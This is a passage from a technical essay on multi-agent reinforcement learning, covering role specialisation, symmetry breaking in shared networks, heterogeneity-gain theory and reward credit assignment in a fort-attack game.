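The last row shows a clear failure. A team of two agents had never trained with an agent acting third, and when a third agent joined, the team never chose three different actions, which is worse than random guessing. Training also failed to converge with five agents, even when Patil and colleagues added shaping rewards. Random play succeeds less than 4% of the time in the five-agent game, so there are few successes to learn from. Agents can therefore have a way to break symmetry and still not learn to use it.

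The method transferred between team sizes much better in games with space and movement. Patil and colleagues trained four agents to spread out over four landmarks, and the same policy worked for teams of two to eight. In another game, where agents collected food that kept reappearing in random places, the network did about as well without the mask because the agents already had different surroundings to respond to.

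Patil and colleagues also tested the method in SMACLite, a simplified version of a benchmark based on combat in the video game StarCraft. After training in five-against-five battles, the team won 83% of them, while every method it was compared with won all of them. In eight-against-eight battles, it won 49.7% without further training. The same network won none of these larger battles without the mask, and none when the mask was replaced with dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network. They conclude that the ordering matters and that noise alone is not enough. This is reasonable for the XOR game, where theory predicts it. For the battles, the evidence is one pair of scenarios, and the method lowered the win rate in the battles the team had trained for.

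The fort game is more like the food game than the XOR game. Its attackers don't need a random order to act differently, because they start in different places and can see where everyone is. An order redrawn at every time step would also be a poor way to decide which attacker waits on the left, because that attacker would probably soon lose its place.

### In the fort, the role follows the place

The attackers start in random places, so each copy of the network receives a different input, with its own state in one part and its teammates' states in another. The shared network can therefore give an attacker on the far left different action probabilities from the four teammates to its right. The attacker that waits is whichever copy happens to be in a place where the network makes waiting likely, rather than a specialist.

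It follows that two attackers who exchanged places should also exchange roles. Because the network ignores the order of the players, the action probabilities of attacker $i$ are the same function $F$ of its own state $X_i$, its teammates' states and the guards' states $Y_k$ as those of any other attacker:

$$\pi_i = F\big(X_i,\ \{X_j : j \neq i\},\ \{Y_k\}\big)$$

If we pause the illustrated game and swap the states of agent 8, which is attacking on the right, and agent 9, which is waiting on the left, each receives exactly the input the other received before, because no other agent has moved. Since both use the same policy, their action probabilities swap too.

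The guards' probabilities stay the same because their network does not distinguish attackers by number. The rules of the game also treat all attackers alike. So, step by step, the rest of the game has the same range of possible outcomes as before with the names 8 and 9 exchanged, which means agent 8 should wait and agent 9 should draw fire.

Deka and Sycara did not try this swap, and success would only confirm that the program matches its description. Partial changes would reveal more. Moving only the waiting attacker to the right would show whether another attacker drops back to replace it. Starting all five close together would show whether small differences in position are enough to produce a split.

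The attackers have no memory and decide afresh at every step, yet their roles last. This is probably because their positions change slowly. An attacker waiting on the left is still on the left one step later, so it receives almost the same input, chooses each action with almost the same probability, and keeps its role until its situation changes.

Deka and Sycara see this as a practical advantage, since "any agent can replace the role of another agent at test time". If a team of robots depended on one specially trained infiltrator, losing that robot would end the plan. They also mention that designers who want fixed roles could give some members of a team a different final part of the network, for example one version for aggressive guards and another for defensive ones. Guards of the two types would then no longer be interchangeable.

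An agent that is able to take over a role may not do so. If the guards shot the waiting attacker while its four teammates were fighting on the right, one of the four would have to withdraw and cross the field before it could slip in on the left, and the network would have to make those moves likely. Deka and Sycara did not remove attackers during a game to see whether others took their places.

### Training that preserves symmetry

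Training can help or hinder symmetry breaking. Many training programs, including common versions of PPO, add an entropy bonus, scaled by the entropy coefficient $\alpha$, which favours policies that spread their probability over many actions. This bonus keeps agents from settling on one behaviour too early.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that in cooperative games where all agents share one reward, making this bonus strong enough, with $\alpha$ above some value, leads training to the same joint policy from every starting point. That policy preserves all the symmetries of the game. For example, if two actions are interchangeable in the rules, the policy gives them equal probability.

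The effect is easy to calculate in the XOR game with separate policies. Without an entropy bonus, the two policies take different actions. Near the point where both choose at random, a small split increases the reward and reduces the entropy bonus, both in proportion to the square of the split. When $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the loss is larger than the gain, so both policies return to choosing at random and the team succeeds half the time, as it would with shared weights.

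Forkel and colleagues studied the benefits of preserving symmetry. Teams trained separately often develop different conventions, so their members play badly together. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, two-player teams trained with $\alpha = 0.01$ averaged 24.51, but pairs mixed from different training runs averaged 15.45. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the original teams averaged 24.48 and the mixed pairs 24.45. After training, the players always took their most probable action, which removed the randomness that the bonus had encouraged.

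Forkel and colleagues constructed small games in which a strong bonus prevents agents from finding even the best policy that preserves symmetry. In Yokai, a more complex game, making separately trained players compatible required a bonus so strong that they could hardly learn to coordinate. The theorem applies to an idealised form of training, with a separate adjustable number for every action in every situation and perfectly smooth updates. An earlier version of the paper extended the theorem to the noisy, step-by-step updates that real programs make, but Forkel and colleagues withdrew that extension after finding a mistake in its proof.

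The theorem covers symmetries of situations and actions, such as swapping left and right, but not swapping one agent for another. The fort game has this left-right symmetry because mirroring the field leaves the rules unchanged. Sending four attackers to the right and one to the left should work as well as the reverse, provided the guards do not tend to favour one side.

A policy that preserved this symmetry could still produce a diversion. It would respond to a mirrored starting position with a mirrored attack, so the lone attacker would be on each side in about half the games. A policy that had broken the symmetry would favour one side. Counting the sides over a few hundred games with the released networks would show whether the attackers in the fort had learned a convention about left and right or a more general rule about where they stand relative to one another.

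## When dividing a team into roles pays

Agents that can take different roles do not always benefit from doing so. A team has to split up to guard two doors, but lifting a heavy beam takes everyone. Amir and colleagues explain the difference by how the reward combines the agents' efforts. Their theory gives exact answers for simple games, but it is harder to apply to the fort, where the value of splitting up depends on how opponents react.

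### Heterogeneity gain

The theory deals with $N$ agents and $M$ tasks. Each agent has one unit of effort, and $r_{ij}$ is the part of it that agent $i$ spends on task $j$. Effort can stand for any contribution, such as how close an agent is to a goal. An inner operator $T_j$ turns all the agents' efforts on task $j$ into a score for that task, and an outer operator $U$ turns the task scores into a single reward for the team:

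$$R = U\big(T_1(r_{11},\dots,r_{N1}),\ \dots,\ T_M(r_{1M},\dots,r_{NM})\big)$$

The order of the inputs can't affect either operator's result, and more effort or a higher task score can't lower it. The agents therefore start out interchangeable, and a team can't gain from dividing into roles merely because one member is better at something.

The operators represent what the job requires. The inner operator is the maximum if one agent is enough for a task, because only the largest effort counts, and the minimum if everyone must take part. The outer operator is the minimum if the team has to do every task, and the maximum if any one task is enough.

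In a uniform team, all agents divide their effort in the same way, for example 80% on one task and 20% on the other. In a mixed team, each agent can choose its own division. The heterogeneity gain is the best reward a mixed team can get minus the best reward a uniform team can get:

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{het}} - R_{\text{hom}}$$

Suppose a team of two agents has to do two tasks, each of which needs one agent. Each task's score is the maximum effort either agent puts into it (the inner operator), and the team's score is the minimum of the two task scores (the outer operator). If both agents put a fraction $c$ of their effort into the first task and $1-c$ into the second, the task scores are $c$ and $1-c$. The lower score is largest when $c = \tfrac12$, so a uniform team gets at most 1/2. If each agent instead puts all its effort into a different task, both task scores are 1 and the team gets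 1, a heterogeneity gain of 1/2.

If doing either task is enough, the outer operator is the maximum. Two agents that both work on the first task get 1, which is also the most a mixed team can get, so the gain from dividing the team into roles is zero.

### Even and uneven effort

The general result depends on whether a task benefits from even or uneven effort. Two agents can split one unit of effort as (1, 0), (0.75, 0.25) or (0.5, 0.5). As the split becomes more even, the maximum falls from 1 to 0.75 to 0.5. An operator, such as the maximum, is Schur-convex if evening out the same total never raises its value, and strictly Schur-convex if doing so always lowers it. An operator is Schur-concave if evening out the same total never lowers its value. The minimum is Schur-concave, and in this example it rises from 0 to 0.25 to 0.5. The mean stays at 0.5 and is both Schur-convex and Schur-concave.

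Many operators add up some function of each agent's effort. Such an operator is Schur-convex if the function curves upwards, as the square does, and Schur-concave if it curves downwards, as the square root does.

Amir and colleagues prove three theorems about efforts that agents can divide freely:

- If every inner operator is strictly Schur-convex, and the outer operator rises whenever any task score rises, the heterogeneity gain is positive. The exception is when every best uniform plan puts the whole team on one task, in which case the gain may be zero.
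- If every inner operator is Schur-concave, the gain is zero.
- If the task scores always add up to the same total, a task that nobody works on scores zero, no score is negative, and the outer operator is strictly Schur-convex, the gain is zero.

The proof of the first theorem starts from a uniform plan and rearranges it. Suppose each of five agents spends 80% of its effort on task A and 20% on task B, for totals of four units and one unit. Four agents working only on A and one working only on B supply the same totals, but the effort on each task is now divided as unevenly as possible, so both task scores rise. For example, if a task score is the sum of the squared efforts, A's score rises from 3.2 to 4 and B's from 0.2 to 1.

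The outer operator determines whether the team's reward exceeds the best uniform reward. If it adds the square roots of the two scores, every uniform plan gets about 2.24, a split into four and one gets 3, and a split into three and two gets about 3.15. The theorem's exception covers the case where the operator adds the scores themselves. A uniform team can then put everyone on A and get 5, which no split can beat.

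The second theorem reverses the rearrangement by averaging the agents' efforts on each task. This turns any mixed plan into a uniform one with the same totals, without lowering any task's score. In the third theorem, the best plan puts the entire score into one task, and a uniform team can do that by assigning every agent to it.

The minimum does not satisfy the first theorem's condition on the outer operator, because raising any score but the lowest leaves it unchanged. Amir and colleagues therefore work out the gains for minimum, mean and maximum case by case. They also consider all-or-nothing effort, where an agent must choose a single task. Their results, for teams with at least as many agents as tasks, are:

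| Outer operator | Inner minimum | Inner mean | Inner maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 0, or ⌊N/M⌋/N with all-or-nothing effort | (M − 1)/M, or 1 with all-or-nothing effort |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | (M − 1)/M |
| Maximum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, so five agents and two tasks give ⌊5/2⌋/5, or 0.4. All-or-nothing effort raises the gain in two cells because a uniform team can then work on only one task.

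This difference matters in contests too. In the Colonel Blotto game, colonels spread troops over several battlefields and win those where they have more troops than the opponent. Amir and colleagues analyse a team of colonels facing an opponent whose strategy never changes, and find that the team gains nothing by dividing into roles. If the best plan sends 80% of the team's troops to one battlefield and 20% to another, every colonel can send troops in those proportions. An attacker in the fort game can't split itself between places, so a team of attackers can only produce such a distribution if its members go to different places.

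Some tasks need several agents at once. In level-based foraging, a common test game, agents on a grid collect food items, and an item may need two or more agents to collect it. If six agents face three items that each need two, three pairs can collect everything in one step, while a team that always moves together collects one item at a time. The team divides the work between pairs, and both members of a pair do the same thing.

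### Testing the theory with learning agents

Amir and colleagues tested these predictions by training teams with a multi-agent version of PPO. They compared teams whose members had separate networks with teams that shared one. This comparison differs slightly from the one in the definition, because agents with a shared network can still behave differently if their observations let them, as the sensing-range experiment showed. The measured gains from separate networks therefore depend on what the agents could observe, and may be less than the full value of dividing the work.

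In the simplest test, a matrix game without movement or observations, each agent only chose how to divide its effort. The other tests were games with movement. The table gives the average gain and the standard deviation across training runs. The games use different reward scales, so the sizes of the gains cannot be compared between them.

| Game | Runs | Outer minimum, inner maximum | Outer mean, inner maximum | Range of averages where theory predicts no gain |
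|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, four agents and four tasks, divisible effort | 9 | 0.690 ± 0.026 | 0.722 ± 0.002 | −0.037 to 0.029 |
| Multi-goal capture | 9 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | −0.08 to 0.01 |
| Tag, two chasers and two escapees | 9 | 3.47 ± 0.23 | 0.36 ± 1.44 | −0.30 to 0.00 |
| Tag, eight chasers and three escapees | 8 | 1.243 ± 0.615 | −0.990 ± 1.025 | −3.709 to −0.196 |
| Football | 6 | 1.76 ± 0.72 | 1.18 ± 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.01 |

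In the matrix game, theory predicts a gain of 0.75 for both combinations. Amir and colleagues call the match with this prediction exact, but it is exact only when each agent must choose one task, and approximate for the divisible efforts in the table. Multi-goal capture is the game with two agents and two goals from the previous section. Amir and colleagues attribute its smaller gain under the outer mean to the many good uniform strategies that this reward allows. The outer minimum allows only one, steering to the exact midpoint, and teams with a shared network seldom find it.

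In two-against-two tag, played among randomly placed obstacles, the chasers learn while the escapees follow fixed rules. A chaser's effort on an escapee is 1 if it has caught that escapee and 0 otherwise. The reward takes the maximum effort on each escapee (the inner maximum), then the minimum across escapees (the outer minimum), so the team earns nothing until it has caught both, and then earns a reward at every time step. Teams with separate networks went after both escapees, while teams with a shared network concentrated on one.

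The tag results support the theory less consistently than the headline gain of 3.47 alone would. An outer minimum with an inner mean gave a gain of 1.68 ± 0.24, about half as much, as the theory predicts. The theory predicts the same gain for an outer mean with an inner maximum, but the measured gain was only 0.36, with a standard deviation four times as large. With that much variation, nine runs are too few to show that the gain was positive.

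The larger game of tag had longer episodes of 1,000 steps. Separate networks again helped when the team had to catch everyone, but they did worse than a shared network under all three control rewards. Amir and colleagues list an outer mean with an inner maximum among these controls, but their theory predicts a gain for that reward, so either the label is wrong or the result contradicts the theory. The gain should never be negative in theory, since a mixed team can always behave uniformly, but separate networks can do worse in practice because they are slower to learn uniform behaviour. In a matrix game with eight agents who all had to choose the same task, separate networks scored 0.75 lower on average than a shared one. Amir and colleagues report that longer training shrinks such losses towards zero.

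Football is the test most like the fort, because there is an opponent to keep busy. Two learning agents start in midfield, with the ball between them and the goal, and a defender that follows fixed rules chases the ball. One part of the reward is for moving the ball towards the goal and keeping the defender away from it. Amir and colleagues added a second part based on two tasks, getting close to the ball and getting close to the defender. The theory correctly predicted which combinations favoured separate networks, even though it covered only this second part. One control, with a minimum at both levels, had a standard deviation of 0.73, so its average of −0.08 over six runs is not very precise.

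The division of labour in football was designed, however, because the added reward specified both jobs, unlike the rewards in the fort game.

Amir and colleagues also searched for rewards under which separate networks help most. Their algorithm, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), trains both kinds of team and repeatedly adjusts the reward to widen the gap between them. It can do this gradually because each operator has a parameter that brings it close to the minimum at large negative values, makes it the mean at zero, and brings it close to the maximum at large positive values. Over 13 runs in multi-goal capture, the search started with both operators at the mean and moved the inner one towards the maximum and the outer one towards the minimum. In three further runs, it started with the inner parameter at −5 and the outer one at 5, and ended at about 23 and −17. The search does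 not use the theory, but it found the kind of reward that the theory favours.

### When generalists do better

In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) look for the cause of specialization in the agents' surroundings instead of their reward. Two cooks with enough room and equipment can each make whole soups side by side. If they would keep waiting for the same pot, it is better for one to bring ingredients while the other serves.

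Their prediction adapts Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much faster a job runs on several processors when they can't share all of it. Let $f_i$ be the fraction of the work time that subtask $i$ takes, and $B_i$ the number of agents that can do it at once. The speed-up from adding an $N$th agent who also does the whole job is:

$$s_i = \frac{\min(N, B_i)}{\min(N-1, B_i)}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i / s_i}$$

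Mieczkowski and colleagues call $S$ the task parallelizability. If two cooks can do every step at the same time, $S = 2$, so the second cook doubles the output. If there is only one pot and cooking takes 40% of the time, the cooks can split only the other 60%, so $S$ is $1/(0.4 + 0.3)$, or about 1.43. The closer $S$ is to 1, the less a second generalist adds and the more reason the cooks have to specialise. When $S$ is high, generalists should be faster, because specialists have to wait for each other.

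They tested this in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two agents share a reward for delivering soups. They scored specialisation from 0, when both agents perform the same mix of actions, to 1, when their actions do not overlap. Across 3,200 kitchens, using the best-performing of five training runs for each, agents tended to specialise less where predicted parallelizability was higher (correlation −0.486). In a smaller experiment with kitchens of equal size, the correlation was −0.667, and specialisation averaged 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two.

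These results complement the theory of heterogeneity gain, which predicts that dividing a team into roles brings no gain when the reward is a simple sum. The reward here is such a sum, because every soup earns the same amount whoever delivers it. Yet the best-performing teams mostly specialised when there was only one pot. A shortage in the environment can therefore make division worthwhile even when the reward alone does not.

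The kitchen experiments also show that agents may specialise when they should not. In a third experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues enlarged a kitchen without changing the best strategy, which for three-onion soup was for both agents to do everything. From the smallest kitchen to the largest, average specialisation rose from 0.31 to 0.75 and the reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. They attribute this to a specialist having fewer routes and steps to learn, so that training finds that strategy first and fails to move on to a better one. They write that this happens even if the area that agents can explore stays the same, but their statistics for that version of the experiment show no significant rise in specialisation as the kitchens grew.

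### What makes a split pay in the fort

If we treat attacks on the left and right of the fort as two tasks, one attacker is enough for each task and one successful task wins the game. Both operators are then the maximum, and the predicted gain is zero. Under the winning condition alone, splitting the five attackers between the two sides has no advantage over sending them all left.

The prediction changes if the tasks are "draw the guards" and "reach the fort". One attacker is enough for each task, so the inner operator is the maximum. The team needs both tasks done to win, so the outer operator is the minimum. This combination has the largest gain, and it fits what the attackers did. But "draw the guards" is a task only because the guards turn towards attackers who press forward. The game's rules don't list it, so choosing it as a task assumes the response that makes the split useful.

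A simplified fort shows how much depends on the guards. Suppose that they kill every attacker on a side they cover and miss everyone on a side they leave open. The attackers choose their sides without knowing which will be open, and their team gets 1 if anyone reaches the fort and 0 otherwise. The best average results, after the attackers have had time to learn the guards' habits, are:

| What the guards do | All five attackers on one side | Four on one side, one on the other | Gain from splitting |
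|---|---|---|---|
| Always cover the right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cover a side chosen at random | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cover the side with more attackers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cover both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row uses the same reward rule, so the shape of the reward can't explain why the gain varies. For the attackers, the guards' behaviour is part of the game's transition function, and Amir and colleagues leave open when that function makes dividing a team into roles worthwhile.

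Splitting up can also help the attackers without diverting the guards. If the guards choose a side at random, the attackers gain only because they have someone on each side. The four attackers draw the guards away from the fifth only when the guards go to the larger group. A high win rate for divided attackers would therefore not show that diversion was the cause.

This model does not explain why only one attacker is left behind, since a split into three and two would work equally well. The foraging game suggests that keeping the guards busy may require a minimum number of attackers. If that number is four, only one is left for the other side.

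Task parallelizability is also hard to apply here. Every attacker can make the whole journey alone, with plenty of open ground and no equipment to share. Without guards, that would favour generalists who all head for the fort. Guards firing to the right create a bottleneck on that side, since sending more attackers into their fire may achieve little. But this bottleneck moves when the guards turn, unlike the fixed ones in Overcooked's kitchens, where the agents also have no opponents trying to block whichever route they choose.

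The attackers learned to split, but this does not show that splitting was their best strategy, as the oversized kitchens illustrate. The released networks would allow a more direct test. Researchers could keep the guards from checkpoint 1600 fixed, train a new team of attackers against them whose members have to stay together, and compare how often the guards lose to this team and to the attackers from checkpoint 1600. The new team needs this training because heterogeneity gain compares the best mixed team with the best uniform one, and a uniform team that has never practised against these guards could lose for reasons other than staying together. The result would apply only to these guards, since later ones may cover both sides.

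Both accounts also assume that teammates share one reward, but the attackers in the fort game do not. Dividing into roles can therefore raise the team's chance of winning while lowering the rewards of the attackers that draw fire.

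## Who is rewarded when some agents draw fire

Under the published rules, the attackers on the right get a small reward for approaching and a penalty if the guards shoot them, while only the attacker that reaches the fort gets the large reward. Deka and Sycara call the reward structure symmetric, meaning that the same rules apply to every attacker, though attackers can receive different amounts. The rules don't reward diversion itself, so something else must explain why training would keep several attackers doing something that mainly benefits another one.

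### What an attacker earns by advancing

Deka and Sycara do not publish the sizes of the rewards, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose an attacker earns 1 for approaching the fort, loses 3 if the guards shoot it, and earns 10 for reaching the fort. Staying back earns nothing. If the guards shoot 80% of the attackers that advance on the right, the expected rewards for advancing are:

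| Situation of the advancing attacker | Approach | Risk of being shot | Fort bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can't get in, and only the attacker that gets in receives the bonus | +1 | −2.4 | 0 | −1.4 |
| It has a 20% chance of getting in, and only the attacker that gets in receives the bonus | +1 | −2.4 | +2 | +0.6 |
| It can't get in, but it raises a teammate's chance by 60 percentage points, and every attacker receives the bonus | +1 | −2.4 | +6 | +4.6 |

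An attacker that receives only its own rewards should therefore stay back if it has no chance of getting in, but with these numbers it should advance if its chance exceeds 14%. If the whole team receives the bonus, even an attacker with no chance should advance, provided this helps a teammate enough.

*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) uses similar proportions to train a guard for the game. The guard loses 0.3 if an attacker shoots it and 1 if an attacker reaches the fort. These rewards are for a guard in a modified game, so we can't infer from them what Deka and Sycara's attackers received.

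Attackers can also earn rewards by hitting guards, as some tried to do in the games that Dodampegama and Sridharan ran at the deceive checkpoint. If a hit were worth 3, an attacker with no chance of getting in would break even by landing about half its attacks, before any penalties for missing. Its fighting would divert the guards even if training had favoured fighting only for the reward from hits.

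### Sharing weights does not share rewards

Whether the infiltrator's bonus also rewards the attackers that helped it depends on how the program calculates each update, even though all the attackers run one network. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, worked out what parameter sharing does when agents receive separate rewards. They point out that parameter sharing does not require a common reward, unlike the two other training methods that Gupta and colleagues compared with it in 2017.

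The program records what each agent observed, did and received, and treats these records as separate experiences of the same policy. For $n$ agents with shared weights $\theta$, the simplest policy-gradient update follows the average of $n$ gradients:

$$\nabla_{\text{shared}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i, \qquad g_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{t'} r_{t'}^i\right]$$

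The first factor in $g_i$ is the change in the weights that would make agent $i$'s action $a_t^i$ more likely when it observes $s_t^i$. The second factor is the discounted reward $r^i$ that agent $i$ itself received from then on. When an attacker decides to advance on the right, the weight change for that action is therefore multiplied by that attacker's later rewards, which do not include a teammate's bonus.

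Vadori and colleagues describe the same update in another way. Let $V_i(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be agent $i$'s expected return when it uses policy $\pi_1$ and all the others use $\pi_2$, and let $\hat V$ be the average of these returns over the agents:

$$\hat V(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}V_i(\pi_1,\pi_2), \qquad \nabla_{\text{shared}}=\nabla_{1}\hat V(\pi_\theta,\pi_\theta)$$

Here $\nabla_1$ is the gradient with respect to the first policy only. On average, the update is the same as if the program picked one agent at random and improved that agent's return while the others kept their old policy. Every agent then receives the new weights.

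The team's average return is $\hat V(\pi_\theta,\pi_\theta)$, and a change in the weights affects both of the policies in it:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\hat V(\pi_\theta,\pi_\theta)=\nabla_1\hat V+\nabla_2\hat V$$

The update leaves out $\nabla_2\hat V$, which covers the effects of agents on one another's returns. Each of five attackers can affect its own return and those of its four teammates, for 25 effects in all. Training with individual rewards uses only the five effects of attackers on their own returns. It omits the other 20, including any help that an attacker on the right gives to the one on the left.

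If all attackers share a reward, each $g_i$ measures agent $i$'s effect on the whole team's return, so the average of the five gradients points in the direction that improves the team's result.

When an attacker draws fire in one game, that diversion gets no credit for a bonus the attacker earns as the infiltrator in a later game, even though the attackers can swap roles and share a network. The program weights each action only by the rewards that followed it in the same game.

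The infiltrator's bonus can still affect its teammates because all the attackers share the same weights. An update that makes the infiltrator more likely to move forward may also make teammates with similar observations move forward, whether or not their advance helped anyone. Training each attacker with its own network would remove this effect.

The derivation also applies to the fort, with small adjustments. PPO limits each update and uses a critic, but neither transfers rewards between attackers. For any one update of the attackers, the guards are part of the environment.

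### An equilibrium that can leave the team worse off

Vadori and colleagues call a policy $\pi^*$ a shared equilibrium if no other policy would give a randomly chosen agent a higher expected return while all the others keep $\pi^*$:

$$\hat V(\pi^*,\pi^*)\ \ge\ \hat V(\pi,\pi^*)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

This is a Nash equilibrium in a game where the players choose policies, meaning that no player gains by changing policy alone. Vadori and colleagues compare it to asking two people to submit chess programs before a coin toss decides who plays White. Each program has to play both colours well. The attackers' network likewise has to work for an attacker that starts on the left and for one that starts on the right.

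A shared equilibrium need not give the team its best result. In the illustrative game, an attacker on the right might be unable to get in but able to raise a teammate's chance of doing so by 60 percentage points. If only the attacker that gets in receives the bonus, the one on the right loses 1.4 by advancing, while its teammate gains 6. Advancing would earn the pair 4.6 more in total, but a policy that keeps the right attacker back can still be a shared equilibrium, because that attacker would lose by changing its behaviour alone.

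Vadori and colleagues prove that repeated improvements lead to a shared equilibrium if the game has a property they call extended transitivity. Roughly, this means that some measure of skill rises whenever an agent finds a policy that does clearly better than the one everyone is using. If each improvement exceeds a fixed amount, training comes within that amount of an equilibrium after finitely many steps. The condition rules out games in which improvements cycle, as they can when agents choose between advancing and waiting.

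### The attacker that waits

Unlike its teammates on the right, the attacker on the left can gain from the diversion through its own rewards. Suppose rushing with the others would give it a 20% chance of reaching the fort, for an expected reward of 0.6. If it waits ten steps while they keep the guards busy, its chance rises to 70%, and the guards shoot it in the other 30% of games. Its expected reward is then 1 − 0.9 + 7, or 7.1. Discounting by 0.95 per step for ten steps reduces this to about 4.3, still much higher than the 0.6 from rushing.

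Waiting helps only if others advance. If all five wait, the guards are as ready as before, and the delay reduces the 0.6 to about 0.4. An attacker would then do better to advance immediately, assuming it still had a 20% chance. So when the other four all make the same choice, an attacker does better with the opposite one. No measure of skill can rank each policy above the other, so this game lacks extended transitivity and the convergence proof does not cover it. Training may still settle on a policy that assigns the two roles by position, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

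One of the game's penalties may also affect when the waiting attacker goes in. The last attacker, if killed by the guards, receives a large negative reward on top of the usual penalty for being shot. If the extra penalty is 10 in the illustrative game, the last survivor needs a 52% chance of success to make an advance worthwhile, compared with 15% while a teammate is still alive. An attacker that stays back until time runs out loses nothing, according to the published list. These rules favour going in while others are still fighting, which is close to the timing Deka and Sycara describe.

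The attacker on the left may therefore be exploiting its teammates' advance without any reward for cooperation. The order the strategies appeared in fits this, since attackers were already rushing the fort in the sneak stage, before any learned to hold back.

### Two explanations for the advance on the right

The attackers on the right may be failed infiltrators rather than agents sacrificing themselves for the team. On this reading, each advances because it has some chance of reaching the fort and is rewarded for approaching it, and the guards' response happens to help the attacker on the left.

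Alternatively, the attackers drawing fire may advance because their returns include the team's success. Training would then favour drawing fire even for an attacker that could never get in, if it helped a teammate enough.

The published list of rewards supports the first explanation. Deka and Sycara state that every agent's reward has a team component. This is true of the guards, but the list contains no shared reward for the attackers.

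The program could still combine the attackers' rewards before calculating their returns. Deka and Sycara say that teammates share experiences through their common weights, which means only that all their records train one network. The notes to their code repository give neither the reward values nor the way returns are combined. They built the training algorithm on marl_transfer, the code from earlier work on cooperative teams by Agarwal, Kumar and Sycara. A common return would be natural in a cooperative game, so the fort program may have inherited one. The lines of code that store each attacker's reward before the PPO update would show whether it did.

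The later win rates are also consistent with both explanations. The attackers won 93% of Dodampegama and Sridharan's three-against-three baseline games at checkpoint 1600. If every win came from reaching the fort and all three attackers were equally likely to reach it, each would have a chance of about 31%, and advancing would increase an attacker's expected individual reward under the illustrative numbers. But if the waiting attacker reached the fort in 80% of games and the other two shared the remaining 13%, those two would each have only a 6.5% chance and would do worse by advancing. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to count how often each attacker reached the fort, based on where it was when the attack began.

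Even if the attackers on the right did worse by advancing, this would not prove that they received a team reward. The guards were still learning, so rushing may have worked earlier and stopped working shortly before the checkpoint. Training changes the policy gradually, so the attackers could keep rushing for some time after that.

### Ablations that would separate the explanations

Checkpoint 1240, the last released one before the diversion, would be a good starting point. Researchers could continue training from there under different reward rules, with several random seeds for each, and see whether the attackers still learn to split. The repository has a command for training guards alone against saved attackers. An equivalent for attackers would let researchers keep the guards fixed, so that changes in the guards' learning do not affect the comparison.

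Removing the reward for approaching would test how much the rush depends on it. In the illustrative game, an attacker with a 20% chance of succeeding itself would then lose 0.4 by advancing instead of gaining 0.6, so training should discourage it from advancing. An attacker that shares the team's bonus and raises a teammate's chance of succeeding by 60 percentage points would still gain 3.6.

Removing this reward for approaching the fort from the start of training would be risky, because attackers might never learn to reach the fort, and the absence of a diversion would then mean little. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a simplified version of the fort game's rewards and found that they needed shaping terms for efficient training without expert examples. They trained only the defenders, against attackers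 that moved at random or swept up one side, so their experiment does not show what happens to a diversion.

The most direct test would compare two versions of the program, one that keeps the attackers' returns strictly separate and one that gives every attacker the fort bonus. If a diversion appeared with separate returns, that would show that a team reward is unnecessary. If it appeared only with the shared bonus, the second explanation would be much stronger.

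Researchers have already developed a way to vary this gradually. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) replaces each agent's individual reward with a team reward that also depends on its teammates' behaviour. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) allows mixtures, using a set of weights called a credo for how much an agent's own reward, its team's and the whole system's count. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) gives the formula, which for an agent with one team is:

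$$R_i^{\text{credo}}=\psi R_i+\phi\, TR_i+\omega\, SR_i,\qquad \psi+\phi+\omega=1$$

Here $R_i$ is the individual reward, $TR_i$ the team reward and $SR_i$ the reward from the whole system. In the fort, the system would include the guards, so $\omega$ should be zero. Suppose the team reward is the average of the five attackers' individual rewards. A hopeless attacker that loses 1.4 by advancing and gives a teammate 6 raises this average by 0.92. Its advance then pays if

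$$-1.4\,\psi+0.92\,(1-\psi)>0,$$

which holds when the team reward has a weight of at least about 60%. If the attackers' advance on the right grew much more common near some such weight, this would be good evidence that the team reward was driving it.

More reward sharing might not produce more diversion, however. In the credo experiments, agents divided labour and specialised when they put some weight on their own or their team's reward, but fully cooperative systems did not take full advantage of this. The problem tended to get worse as more agents shared rewards, and the study suggests this may be partly due to difficulties with credit assignment (working out whose actions earned a reward). In the fort, a common bonus would also reward an attacker that wandered in a corner while a teammate got in. The update would favour the right behaviour on average, but agents might need many more games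 to distinguish a useful diversion from useless wandering. The credo experiments concern groups within one population, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to a team facing learning opponents.

Giving attackers and guards the same penalty for missed shots would test whether the attackers slip past the guards because they are penalised more heavily for missing. If they still used a diversion, the unequal penalty could not be the cause. Deka and Sycara ran a trial without the heavier penalty, but it does not settle the question because they did not report how the attackers won.

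None of the other studies of the fort game discussed here trained attackers under a different reward rule. Rahman and colleagues, Dodampegama and Sridharan, and Zabounidis and colleagues all worked on the guards' side.

Researchers could answer part of this question without any new training by using the released networks to play many pairs of games from the same starting position, letting one attacker on the right advance in one game of each pair and holding it back in the other. With the reward values from the code, they could calculate how the advance changed that attacker's return and its teammates' returns. If the attacker's own return rose, that would be enough to explain the advance. If it fell while its teammates' returns rose, the explanation would have to be pooled returns, spillover from the infiltrator's updates, or a rush that further training would have removed.

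## How competition between learning teams produces and defeats diversions

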